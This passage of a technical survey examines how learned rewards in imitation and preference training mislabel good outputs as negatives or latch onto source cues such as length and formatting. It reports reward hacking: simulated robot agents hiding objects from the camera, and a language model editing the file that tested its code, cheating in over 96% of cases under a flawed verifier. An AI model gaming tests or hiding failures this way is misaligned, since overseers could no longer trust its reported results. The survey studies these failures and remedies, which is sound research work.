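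The reward can rank a bad output above a good one only if the model's good outputs also differ from the demonstrated ones. In the capital-of-Australia example, the improved model wrote A (correct, demonstrators' style), B (correct, model's style) and C (wrong) with probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and C outranked B. If the model had divided its correct answers between A and B in the demonstrators' proportions, the probabilities would have been 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10, and the rewards would have been 0.05 for both A and B and −0.69 for C. In both cases 90% of the negatives are correct answers, but the reward ranks a wrong answer above a correct one only in the first, where the model's mix of styles differs from the demonstrators'.

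Statisticians know this condition from *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a classifier from known positives and a mixed, unlabeled pool. Elkan and Noto, in *Learning classifiers from only positive and unlabeled data* (2008), assume that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the positives. Every positive then has the same chance c of carrying a label, so

P(labeled | y) = c × P(good | y)

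A classifier that predicts which examples are labeled therefore ranks them by how likely they are to be good. The ranking can fail if c varies between good answers. Demonstrators write A often and B rarely, so few examples of B are labeled and the classifier scores B low, even though it is certainly correct.

Bekker and Davis (2018) call random selection a very strong assumption and propose a weaker one in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most positive-unlabeled data have selection biases, for example because people label the examples that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. That paper builds the labeling mechanism into the loss. Someone who knew how often demonstrators pass over each good answer could give the rare demonstrations of B more weight, but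 nobody has these numbers for open-ended text.

### Subtracting the good samples from the loss

When the labeled positives are representative, a classifier can learn to separate good from bad without any labeled negatives. Let η be the share of good examples in the unlabeled pool, which statisticians call the *class prior*. The average loss on the pool mixes the loss on its good members with the loss on its bad ones. Demonstrations show what the good members look like, so we can estimate their part and subtract it:

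(1 − η) × loss on bad samples = loss on all samples − η × loss on demonstrations

Each loss here is the penalty for failing to call an example bad, −log(1 − D). The full positive-unlabeled loss adds the usual reward for recognizing demonstrations:

η × average of −log D over demonstrations + [average of −log(1 − D) over samples − η × average of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations]

Suppose 1,000 model samples contain 500 complete and 500 incomplete answers, and half of the samples are good. The 500 good samples should resemble demonstrations, with 450 complete answers and 50 incomplete ones. Subtracting them leaves 50 complete and 450 incomplete answers, the same proportions as in the bad distribution. The best classifier now gives complete answers 0.90 and incomplete answers 0.10, and the gap between their logits is back to 4.39.

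The best output is η × p/q, as long as this doesn't exceed 1. It rises with p/q, just as the ordinary classifier's output does, so the correction restores the size of the gaps without changing the order. For the improved model in the capital-of-Australia example, η = 0.2 gives 0.80 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.10 for C, so the wrong answer still outranks the correct one written in the model's style.

The bracketed part of the loss estimates a penalty on bad samples, and the true penalty can't be negative. But a large network can memorize the demonstrations and push D toward 1 on each of them. The subtracted term then grows without limit, and the estimate falls far below zero. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) replaces the bracket with zero whenever it is negative. This biases the estimate slightly but makes it usable with large neural networks. Newer methods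 such as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) build on it and focus on harder cases, like unlabeled positives that closely resemble negatives.

### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Xu and Denil used the non-negative loss to train GAIL's discriminator. They argue that the usual goal of imitation is to complete the task, so the discriminator should separate success from failure rather than expert from agent. On this view, demonstrations are known successes, and the agent's behavior is a mixture of successes and failures.

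Their simulated agents had to walk on two legs, lift a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, or stack a red cube on a blue one. The discriminators classified camera images. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

In walking, every method came close to the expert, including the original GAIL. The positive-unlabeled loss helped on the two harder tasks, lifting and stacking. In lifting, the original GAIL's discriminator overfitted from the beginning, and the agent didn't learn. Randomly cropping, flipping and recoloring the images allowed GAIL to learn the task, and adding the positive-unlabeled loss made the agent learn much faster and nearly match the expert. In stacking, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The agent did far better with the positive-unlabeled loss, though it fell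 short of the best possible performance.

Xu and Denil then tested the discriminators for the lifting task on demonstrations held out from training. Both discriminators correctly rejected recordings of failures. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but increasingly rejected the held-out ones as the agent improved. The corrected discriminator accepted all the training and held-out demonstrations, and it also accepted more and more of the agent's behavior.

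An ideal classifier would rank behavior the same way under either loss, so the improvement must come from how networks learn from limited data. Once the agent lifts the object properly, a discriminator that must still reject the agent's behavior has to find another way to distinguish the demonstrations, and with 50 of them it can memorize them. The corrected loss lets the discriminator accept part of the agent's behavior but doesn't specify which part. Xu and Denil point out that this depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

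The correction also helped when the distractor objects in the demonstrations differed in shape from those around the agent, so that their shape showed whether an image came from a demonstration or from the agent.

The same loss can limit reward hacking when people have rated some states directly. The discriminator estimates whether a state resembles the rated ones, and the agent gets no reward for states judged too different. Without this check, the walking agent earned high predicted rewards by holding a walking pose without moving. The lifting agent dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the stacking agent hid all the objects from the camera. With the check, the lifting agents performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, and the stacking agents performed optimally.

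### A class prior that changes during training

The weak point of this method is the choice of η. In tests on a lifting task, a low value made the discriminator reject nearly everything and a high value made it accept nearly everything. Xu and Denil got the best discriminator and the best policy with η = 0.5, and held it there throughout training. But the share of good behavior that η represents starts near zero and rises as the agent learns. They acknowledge that a fixed value isn't strictly correct, and suggest using a schedule or a running estimate.

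Early in training, 0.5 is too high. Suppose none of the agent's behavior is good yet and the discriminator gives demonstrations a D of 0.99. The subtracted term is then 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3, so the bracket is at or below zero whenever the agent's behavior scores 0.9 or less. The loss therefore doesn't push the score of obviously bad behavior below 0.9.

Late in training, an η of 0.5 is too low. If 90% of the samples are good, it gives a logit gap of 1.15 between complete and incomplete answers in the earlier example, compared with 0.68 from an ordinary classifier and 4.39 with the correct η.

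The fixed value probably worked anyway partly because the unlabeled states came from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience, including its earlier failures. The share of good behavior in the buffer therefore changes more slowly than the agent does. By the end of training, the discriminator accepted about half of the agent's behavior, which Xu and Denil read as a correct estimate of η. This is weak evidence, because the loss itself pushes the discriminator toward accepting about that share.

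The problem is easier when the unlabeled data never change. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) trained agents from a fixed pool of 200,000 expert steps and a million random ones. About 17% of the pool was expert behavior, close to the share of 0.2 they set. They report that the results weren't sensitive to this setting. They used the corrected loss mainly to find safe negatives. A first discriminator scored the whole pool, and the 80% of trajectories with the lowest average scores became the negatives for a second discriminator.

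Demonstrations can also mix good and bad samples. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) treat them as unlabeled in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* because only an unknown fraction may be good. This is a real concern, since automatic labels from weak human players hurt performance on Breakout.

For language models, a single η would be wrong for most prompts. The share of good samples may range from nearly all on easy questions to nearly none on hard ones, so the correction would need a separate estimate of η for each prompt.

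### The same subtraction in contrastive learning

Image researchers have the same problem when they train networks without labels. A contrastive loss trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photo, and different representations to randomly drawn photos, which serve as negatives. If one photo in ten shows a dog, about a tenth of the negatives for any dog photo also show dogs, and training pushes their representations away from that photo's.

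*Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) splits the random photos into a share τ⁺ from the same class and a share τ⁻ from other classes. It then estimates the average over true negatives as

(average over random photos − τ⁺ × average over positives) / τ⁻

where each average is of the exponentiated similarity to the original photo. If the averages are 1.4 for random photos and 5 for positives, and τ⁺ is 0.1, the estimate is (1.4 − 0.5)/0.9 = 1. As with η, developers have to estimate τ⁺ or set it by hand.

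According to *I-Con* (2025), the method produces substantially better representations, but the network's outputs no longer form a proper probability distribution. The paper recommends adding uncertainty to the training targets instead, so that every supposed negative has some chance of being a match.

The correction still helps when the negatives are chosen to be hard. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) favors negatives that the network represents as similar to the original, which are also the most likely to be false negatives. On the image dataset STL10, choosing hard negatives and debiasing each improved accuracy by a similar amount, and combining them worked best.

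### Comparing final answers with the expert's

A developer can avoid estimating the share of good samples by checking each sample before labeling it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for questions with short final answers. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic on two sets of reasoning traces:

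- positives: the expert's traces, and the policy's traces that reach the same final answer;
- negatives: the policy's traces that reach a different answer, and corrupted copies of the expert's traces.

For grade-school math, a program made the corrupted copies by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For the other tests, ChatGPT wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options. Both sets therefore contain text in the expert's style and text in the policy's style, so the source of a trace no longer determines its label.

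Fanconi and colleagues tested the effect of the answer check in a small experiment with a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The trained model solved 31% of the problems when every policy trace counted as a negative. Counting traces with matching answers as positives raised this to 56%, and raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding corrupted traces barely changed the number of problems solved, but it made the reward better at picking the best of 16 answers. This is unusually direct evidence of harm from false negatives, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

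The main experiments used three larger models. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with a version of R-AIRL that scores only the last token of each trace. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

| Test and model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
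| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings when Fanconi and colleagues chose its best version for each setting, and the last-token version alone also did so in seven. Only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the margins of error. Scoring every token was much less stable and left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4% on GSM8K, far below fine-tuning.

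When the expert is right, comparing final answers is almost the same as checking correctness, although Fanconi and colleagues call the method verifier-free. Rewarding correct answers directly worked better in all nine settings. The critic can also rank new answers without knowing the solution, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 comparisons. The labels are still imperfect, because a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or go wrong only in its last step.

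### Correct formulas in a different form

Spreadsheet formulas are easy to check because a program can run them. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result when all five cells contain numbers, but if the reference answer is one and the model writes the other, SPIN treats the model's formula as the rejected answer. The same formula can then be the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) estimates that 15% to 20% of a model's sampled formulas are written differently from the reference but give the same result.

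This understates the problem, because pairs with two identical formulas have no effect on SPIN's training. In the first round, 71.4% of the sampled formulas matched the reference exactly and 83.9% gave the same result. Only the 28.6% that differed from the reference could change the model, and about 44% of those (12.5% of all samples) were correct. By the fourth round, 51% of the formulas that differed were correct.

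Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs every sampled formula and uses the outcome to weight its pair. Formulas with a wrong result get full weight as negatives. Exact matches and formulas that fail to run get zero weight. Correct formulas in a different form get a small weight, at most 0.25, which grows with their share of the remaining pairs.

Xie trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 70,000 formulas. The table compares runs with different weights for correct formulas that differ from the reference. In the SPIN run, the model also trained on formulas that failed to execute, so this weight isn't the only difference between that run and the others.

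| Weight | Exact match | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| 1 (ordinary SPIN) | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| 0 | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| 0.10 | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| Adaptive | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Almost all of the gain in formulas with the right result came from ignoring the correct alternatives. The small weight mainly made the model's formulas match the form of the references. Ordinary SPIN peaked at 71.9% exact matches in its second round and then declined, while FormulaSPIN improved in every round.

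The benefit of the adaptive schedule is harder to explain. Going by the reported shares of correct and incorrect formulas, the weight would have risen only from about 0.13 to 0.14 during training. Such a small difference from a fixed weight of 0.10 seems unlikely to raise exact matches by 2.6 points.

In a sample of 500 references, Xie judged that about 18% could be shorter or more idiomatic. To build a comparison model, Xie ran both formulas in each pair, asked GPT-4.1 to choose between them when the results agreed, and counted the reference as the winner when they differed. The model-generated formula won in 28.8% of all pairs. DPO on these pairs reached 72.2% exact matches and 84.5% correct results, about the same as FormulaSPIN after two rounds.

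### Letting a judge reverse the pair

Open-ended answers can't be run, so a check needs a judge. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4o-mini score SPIN's samples and the UltraChat reference answers from 0 to 100. In every round, about 30% of the samples scored at least as high as the reference. Their method, DNPO, makes the higher-scoring answer the chosen one and keeps the original order for ties. (RARO's critic, by contrast, can leave a tie undecided.)

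DNPO also adds trainable noise to the reference model's predictions for rejected answers. Yang and colleagues had noticed that SPIN's samples hardly changed after the first round, and they designed the noise to keep the loss large enough for learning to continue.

The DNPO experiments used 20,000 prompts, with ordinary SPIN as the first round. Over four rounds, the Zephyr model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 61.2, while SPIN ended at about 58.6. A three-billion-parameter Llama model improved less, from 51.4 to 52.8, compared with 51.7 for SPIN. Relabeling and noise each helped when used alone. Relabeling helped most in the round where the model's samples beat the references most often, as one would expect if it works by removing false negatives.

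GPT-4o-mini also preferred DNPO's answers to SPIN's, but it had chosen the training labels, so this comparison favors DNPO. The examples also raise doubts about which answers are rewarded. When a prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing, the reference answer says that it can't buy or review clothes, while the model's answer praises an imaginary blouse. Yang and colleagues count the model's answer as better, which is reasonable if the user wants a sample review. But when another prompt asks about a wine's wooden box, the model trained with DNPO invents its dimensions and a felt lining, while the SPIN model responds that it doesn't have the details. Yang and colleagues present this pair as a success for DNPO.

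In the Southampton example, SPIN trained a model to open with disclaimers because the references did. A judge that ranks detailed answers above disclaimers can train the model to omit the disclaimers. Relabeling therefore removes false negatives only where the judge is right, and it can create new ones when the judge ranks a confident fabrication above an honest answer.

### Asking for bad answers

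Another way to avoid false negatives is to make the negatives bad on purpose. *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model* (2024) instructs the model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot" and give misleading or incorrect answers. Qiao, Liu and colleagues wanted clearer negatives than existing data provide. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a reward model scored the chosen and rejected answers more than one point apart in only about a quarter of pairs.

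A reward model scores the new answer together with the existing ones, so the instruction alone doesn't determine the label. Training raises the probability of the best answer, lowers that of the worst, and ranks the rest by score. If the generating model ignores the instruction and answers well, its answer can still rank highly.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged a reward of −3.43, compared with −4.05 for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred its answers on 20 of 30 test prompts and DPO's on 6. Adding a second instruction that asked for helpful and harmless answers raised the average reward to −2.56. That version won 27 of 30 comparisons with the version that asked only for bad answers, so good examples seem to have added at least as much as bad ones.

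Deliberately bad answers also have a drawback as negatives, because the model would seldom write them without the special instruction, and pushing down an unlikely answer can concentrate probability on outputs that are already likely. Qiao and colleagues also use a penalty with no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the worst answer becomes less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it.

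## Discriminators that detect the source instead of the quality

A classifier trained to separate demonstrations from model samples may learn nothing about quality, even if every demonstration is better than every sample. All the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, so any feature that is more common in one source helps predict the label. A *shortcut feature* is a property, such as length or formatting, that reveals an output's source but not its quality.

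### Why classifiers learn the easy cue

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts the label when one fixed source writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If the classifier guesses whenever the two answers agree on the feature, its accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 × |rate among chosen answers − rate among rejected answers|

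Suppose the wrong answer in the capital-of-Australia example, C, is plainly written, so only B has the cheerful format. The demonstrators name Canberra 95% of the time and use the cheerful format 15% of the time. The table shows how well each feature predicts the source, first for the original model and then for the version that makes two-thirds fewer errors.

| Feature | Original model | More accurate model |
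|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Cheerful format | 67.5% | 77.5% |

Format is the better predictor even at the start, and its advantage grows as the model gets more answers right. It is probably also easier to learn, because recognizing a bulleted list requires no knowledge of geography. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal et al., 2025) cites findings that preference training favors simpler and more common features. Once an easy feature has made the loss small, the remaining gradients are small too, so further training does little to teach the network harder features.

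More data from the same two sources doesn't help, since the difference in rates stays the same. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the chosen answers use bullets in 90% of math problems and 10% of coding problems, and the rejected answers do the reverse, bullets don't predict whether an answer was chosen across the whole dataset, but they predict it with 90% accuracy within each subject.

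If the policy can't change the feature that the discriminator uses to detect the source, its reward stays low whatever it does, but if it can, it may copy the feature and raise its reward without getting any better.

### Cues outside the policy's control

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed the first outcome in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. For each task, people operated the arm by remote control to record 100 demonstrations. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block with irrelevant blue and green blocks nearby. GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks started in the demonstrations. The agent couldn't control where its own blocks started, so it couldn't earn a high reward by lifting well.

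When the agent's training episodes started from the demonstrators' block positions, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to distinguish the agent from the demonstrators, and the agent did much better. Changing the gripper's color in the demonstrations also hurt GAIL. Ordinary regularization, which limits the complexity of the function the network can learn, isn't a full solution because the discriminator needs block positions to detect whether the arm has lifted the right block.

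Żołna and colleagues also measured how much an agent can learn when the discriminator is always right about the source. They gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On plain lifting, the agent reached about half the score of their best method, and with the extra blocks it learned almost nothing. It probably learned something on the easier task because its training memory included the demonstrations, so it could still learn which states were rewarded.

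TRAIL discourages the discriminator from relying on task-irrelevant differences by using the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the human expert nor the agent has done anything useful by then, so any difference between their frames must be irrelevant to the task. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, which makes it unlearn whatever cue it was using. TRAIL also ends an agent's episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behavior rare among the negatives, so the discriminator can still treat success as a sign of the expert.

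The table shows approximate best scores in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Both methods cut episodes short, so they differ only in their use of early frames.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 165 | 155 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | 30 | 180 |

Early frames weren't enough on their own. Without random changes to the images' brightness, color and cropping, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. Early frames also can't reveal a difference that appears later in the episode, such as a human operator's characteristic way of moving.

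Text has no obvious equivalent of these frames, because the first words of an answer already show both its style and some of its content. The closest equivalent would be a set of equally good answers from the two sources, but someone would have to judge which answers are equally good.

### Cues the policy can copy

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how a policy trained against such a discriminator can converge to states that don't represent meaningful behavior. A language model generates every token of its output, so it can copy almost any cue in the text.

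In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. The model went from writing 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs instead cut the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1.

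This experiment used headings as a proxy for quality, so the model did what the team intended. But a difference of one heading would have had the same effect if it had only identified the source. No answer in the data had close to 81 headings, so no pair penalized the excess. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers, by contrast, moved the model to 4.4 headings.

Labels based only on the source can still produce a good model. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, without comparing the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a strong open model, on a set of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 had started from the same model but used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments.

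Curci and colleagues tried this recipe on more models and got much worse results. Judged pairs from many sources improved all six of the models they first trained. Pairs that assumed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one lowered the average scores of three of those models, and the other three stayed level or improved far less than with the judged pairs. A seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 points on average across several single-source pairings.

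Length was an obvious cue in some of these datasets. The chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, but in fewer than half of the OLMo pairs, which also gave poor results. Curci and colleagues then trained a classifier that used only 11 formatting features of answers to math word problems. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

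During DPO, the policy's implicit reward ranked the single-source pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged pairs, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. This is consistent with the policy learning shortcuts, but Curci and colleagues didn't remove the cues and retrain. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and took the two answers in each pair from different tiers. This raised the average gain for three of four models, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points, though judged data still produced much larger gains. The new pairs may also have differed in quality, so the variety of sources isn't the only possible explanation for the improvement.

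The two groups trained different models on different prompts, and their results don't show why the recipe worked in one case and failed in the other.

### Stronger models' answers in safety training

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that preference pairs with a stronger model's answers on the preferred side produced some of the least safe models in its comparison, even though those answers seem like an especially safe choice for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

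The experiments used two models each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data, each model went through DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the answers varied. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer in one version and a larger open model wrote it in another, while the model being trained wrote the rejected answer in both. In a third version, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from those written by 11 models. In the fourth, it picked them from several answers by the model being trained.

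To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is better.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Larger model chosen, own rejected | Judged, 11 models | Judged, own answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 47 | 25 | 10 |
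| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 50 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 69 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 68 | 39 | 29 |

Using the dataset's human-preferred answers as the chosen ones was no better, with attack rates between 31% and 69%. The harm seemed specific to safety, because with general prompts the different sources gave almost the same average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

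When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected answers with hardly any overlap. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Across all six models and the different data sources, training on almost perfectly separable pairs tended to produce unsafe models. Attack rates were lowest with moderately separable pairs, rather than with the pairs that were hardest to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns too little about safety when the two answers differ only slightly.

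They then looked for the cue, using pairs of one human-preferred answer and one of the model's own. The attack rate was 51% with the original data, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of the three changes clearly helped.

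The experiment therefore shows that these pairs are easy to separate and produce unsafe models, but not that a shortcut is the cause. In the best recipe, a reward model judged the model's own pairs, while in the worst, the pairs with GPT-4o were not judged. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. That version would have helped to separate the two explanations, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it. The closest available comparison is the judged pool of 11 models, which did much better than the unjudged pairs and somewhat worse than the model's own judged answers, so judging may account for much of the difference.

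False negatives could also explain part of the result. If GPT-4o and the model both refuse a dangerous request, the model's refusal becomes the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall sharply after training on pairs in which both answers were refusals, even though a judge had ranked them. A model could become less safe this way without learning any stylistic cue.

The advantage of using only the model's own answers also depends on the measure. Under a second, keyword-based measure of attack success, judged answers from the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own judged answers for five of the six models and tied for the sixth.

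### Selecting pairs by their reward margin

Ko and colleagues try to reduce the influence of shortcuts by dropping some pairs. They are concerned with *off-policy* pairs, whose answers don't come from the current policy, and they also object to SPIN's assumption that the reference answer is always better. Their method, SeRA, selects pairs without an outside judge. It first trains the policy on the whole dataset, then computes each pair's margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest margins. The policy also writes several new answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form new pairs. The new pairs with the largest margins replace the ones that were dropped.

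Ko and colleagues tested the selection step with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on the UltraFeedback dataset. Without selection, the trained model's implicit reward correlated with both GPT-4's quality scores and answer length. Selecting by margin kept the correlation with quality and weakened the one with length. Selecting the pairs with the largest differences in GPT-4 score did not reduce the length bias. With Claude 3 as judge, the full method's answers beat those of the fine-tuned starting model 74% of the time on one set of prompts, compared with 55% for ordinary DPO.

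The rationale for selecting pairs with large margins under an early policy is that networks learn clear patterns first and memorize noise and minor features later, so large margins should indicate clear preferences. This is plausible for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers and length predicts the label only weakly. But if all the chosen answers come from GPT-4o and all the rejected ones from the policy, the clearest pattern may be the source. The pairs with the largest margins would then be those whose source is easiest to recognize, and selecting them could make the model rely even more on source instead of quality.

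### Multiplying the score by a verifier

Another approach is to restrict what the discriminator sees. (R-AIRL's relabeling, described earlier, instead breaks the link between source and label.) In the method of Damani and colleagues, called VARL, developers choose a function that extracts relevant features from an answer, and the discriminator compares only those features. The policy's reward is

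verifier's result × D(features)

where the verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, and D is the probability that the features came from a demonstration. In the capital-of-Australia example, the discriminator for the more accurate model gives 0.18 to B, the correct answer in the model's style, and 0.33 to C, which names Sydney. Multiplying by a check for "Canberra" leaves B at 0.18 and reduces C to 0. Style can then affect the ranking of correct answers but can't lift a wrong answer above them.

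Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on bug fixing, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. The discriminator's input was the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were about as small as the human ones. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Training with the discriminator's score alone didn't raise accuracy, but it still produced small edits.

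For stories, the verifier was another language model that compared each story with a human one. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues instead had the verifier model write short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only those. Training became more stable, and the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. The win rate was slightly higher with the verifier alone, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

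The third test used a flawed verifier. The model had to solve arithmetic problems in code, but it could also edit the file that tested its solution. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. With the verifier alone, it cheated over 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues point out that a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, so a per-token penalty barely distinguishes the two.

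Multiplying the two scores matters because cheating answers pass the flawed verifier. If the discriminator gives one a D near 0, the product is also near 0. Adding the scores would still give it a reward of about 1, more than an honest wrong answer could get. The demonstrations also have to be mostly honest. In this test, 10% of them cheated, but if most had, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating.

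### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each answer to eight numbers: two scores from a fixed language model, for helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers that describe the mix of topics, and the answer's length. Its method, PARED, uses logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to separate demonstrations from policy answers. The reward is log D, and the coefficients show what the discriminator has learned to favor.

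GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, policy's answers rejected | 46.9% | 82.0% |
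| Maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best after fine-tuning. However, when both methods started from the same fine-tuned Gemma model, directly maximizing the two scores reached 75.9% and PARED reached 61.8%, so learning feature weights from demonstrations isn't always an advantage.

Even this small discriminator partly detected which model wrote an answer. It separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, once with the special instructions for each audience and once without, the AUC fell to 0.676. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller difference in quality. But when Wiliński and colleagues used the discriminator to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, its choice beat a random one in only 58% of decided comparisons. They suspect that the 16 answers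 were too similar for selection to help much.

The policy could exploit length as a shortcut. The discriminator's coefficients gave longer answers higher rewards, and with a frozen discriminator, average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons, but the model won only 58.1% of comparisons with the original, down from 79.0% before this training. Removing length from the features raised the win rate to 83.7%, even with a frozen discriminator. Refitting the discriminator during training worked about as well, with win rates of 85.8% with length and 84.6% without it.

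With a short list of features, the policy can't learn anything the list leaves out. PARED gives the same reward to two answers with the same scores, topics and length, even if one names Canberra as Australia's capital and the other names Sydney. It can penalize the error only if the model that scores helpfulness gives the wrong answer a lower score.

Choosing the discriminator's features more carefully can help. If the discriminator in the capital example saw only whether an answer named Canberra, it would give A and B 0.51 each and C 0.33, even for the more accurate model. But the policy would then learn nothing from the demonstrators' plain style, which users might prefer. Someone also has to know in advance that the city matters and the bullets don't. Presuming that the model's output is worse was meant to spare people from judging answers, but choosing the features requires some of that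 judgment.

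## Frozen, fresh and replayed negatives

A discriminator learns to score outputs by comparing the demonstrations with one particular set of model samples. As training changes the policy, the policy stops producing those samples, and a score that was exactly right for the old policy can be wrong for the new one. Developers can keep using the old score, retrain the discriminator on new samples only, or retrain it on a mixture of new and old ones.

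### Using the same reward twice

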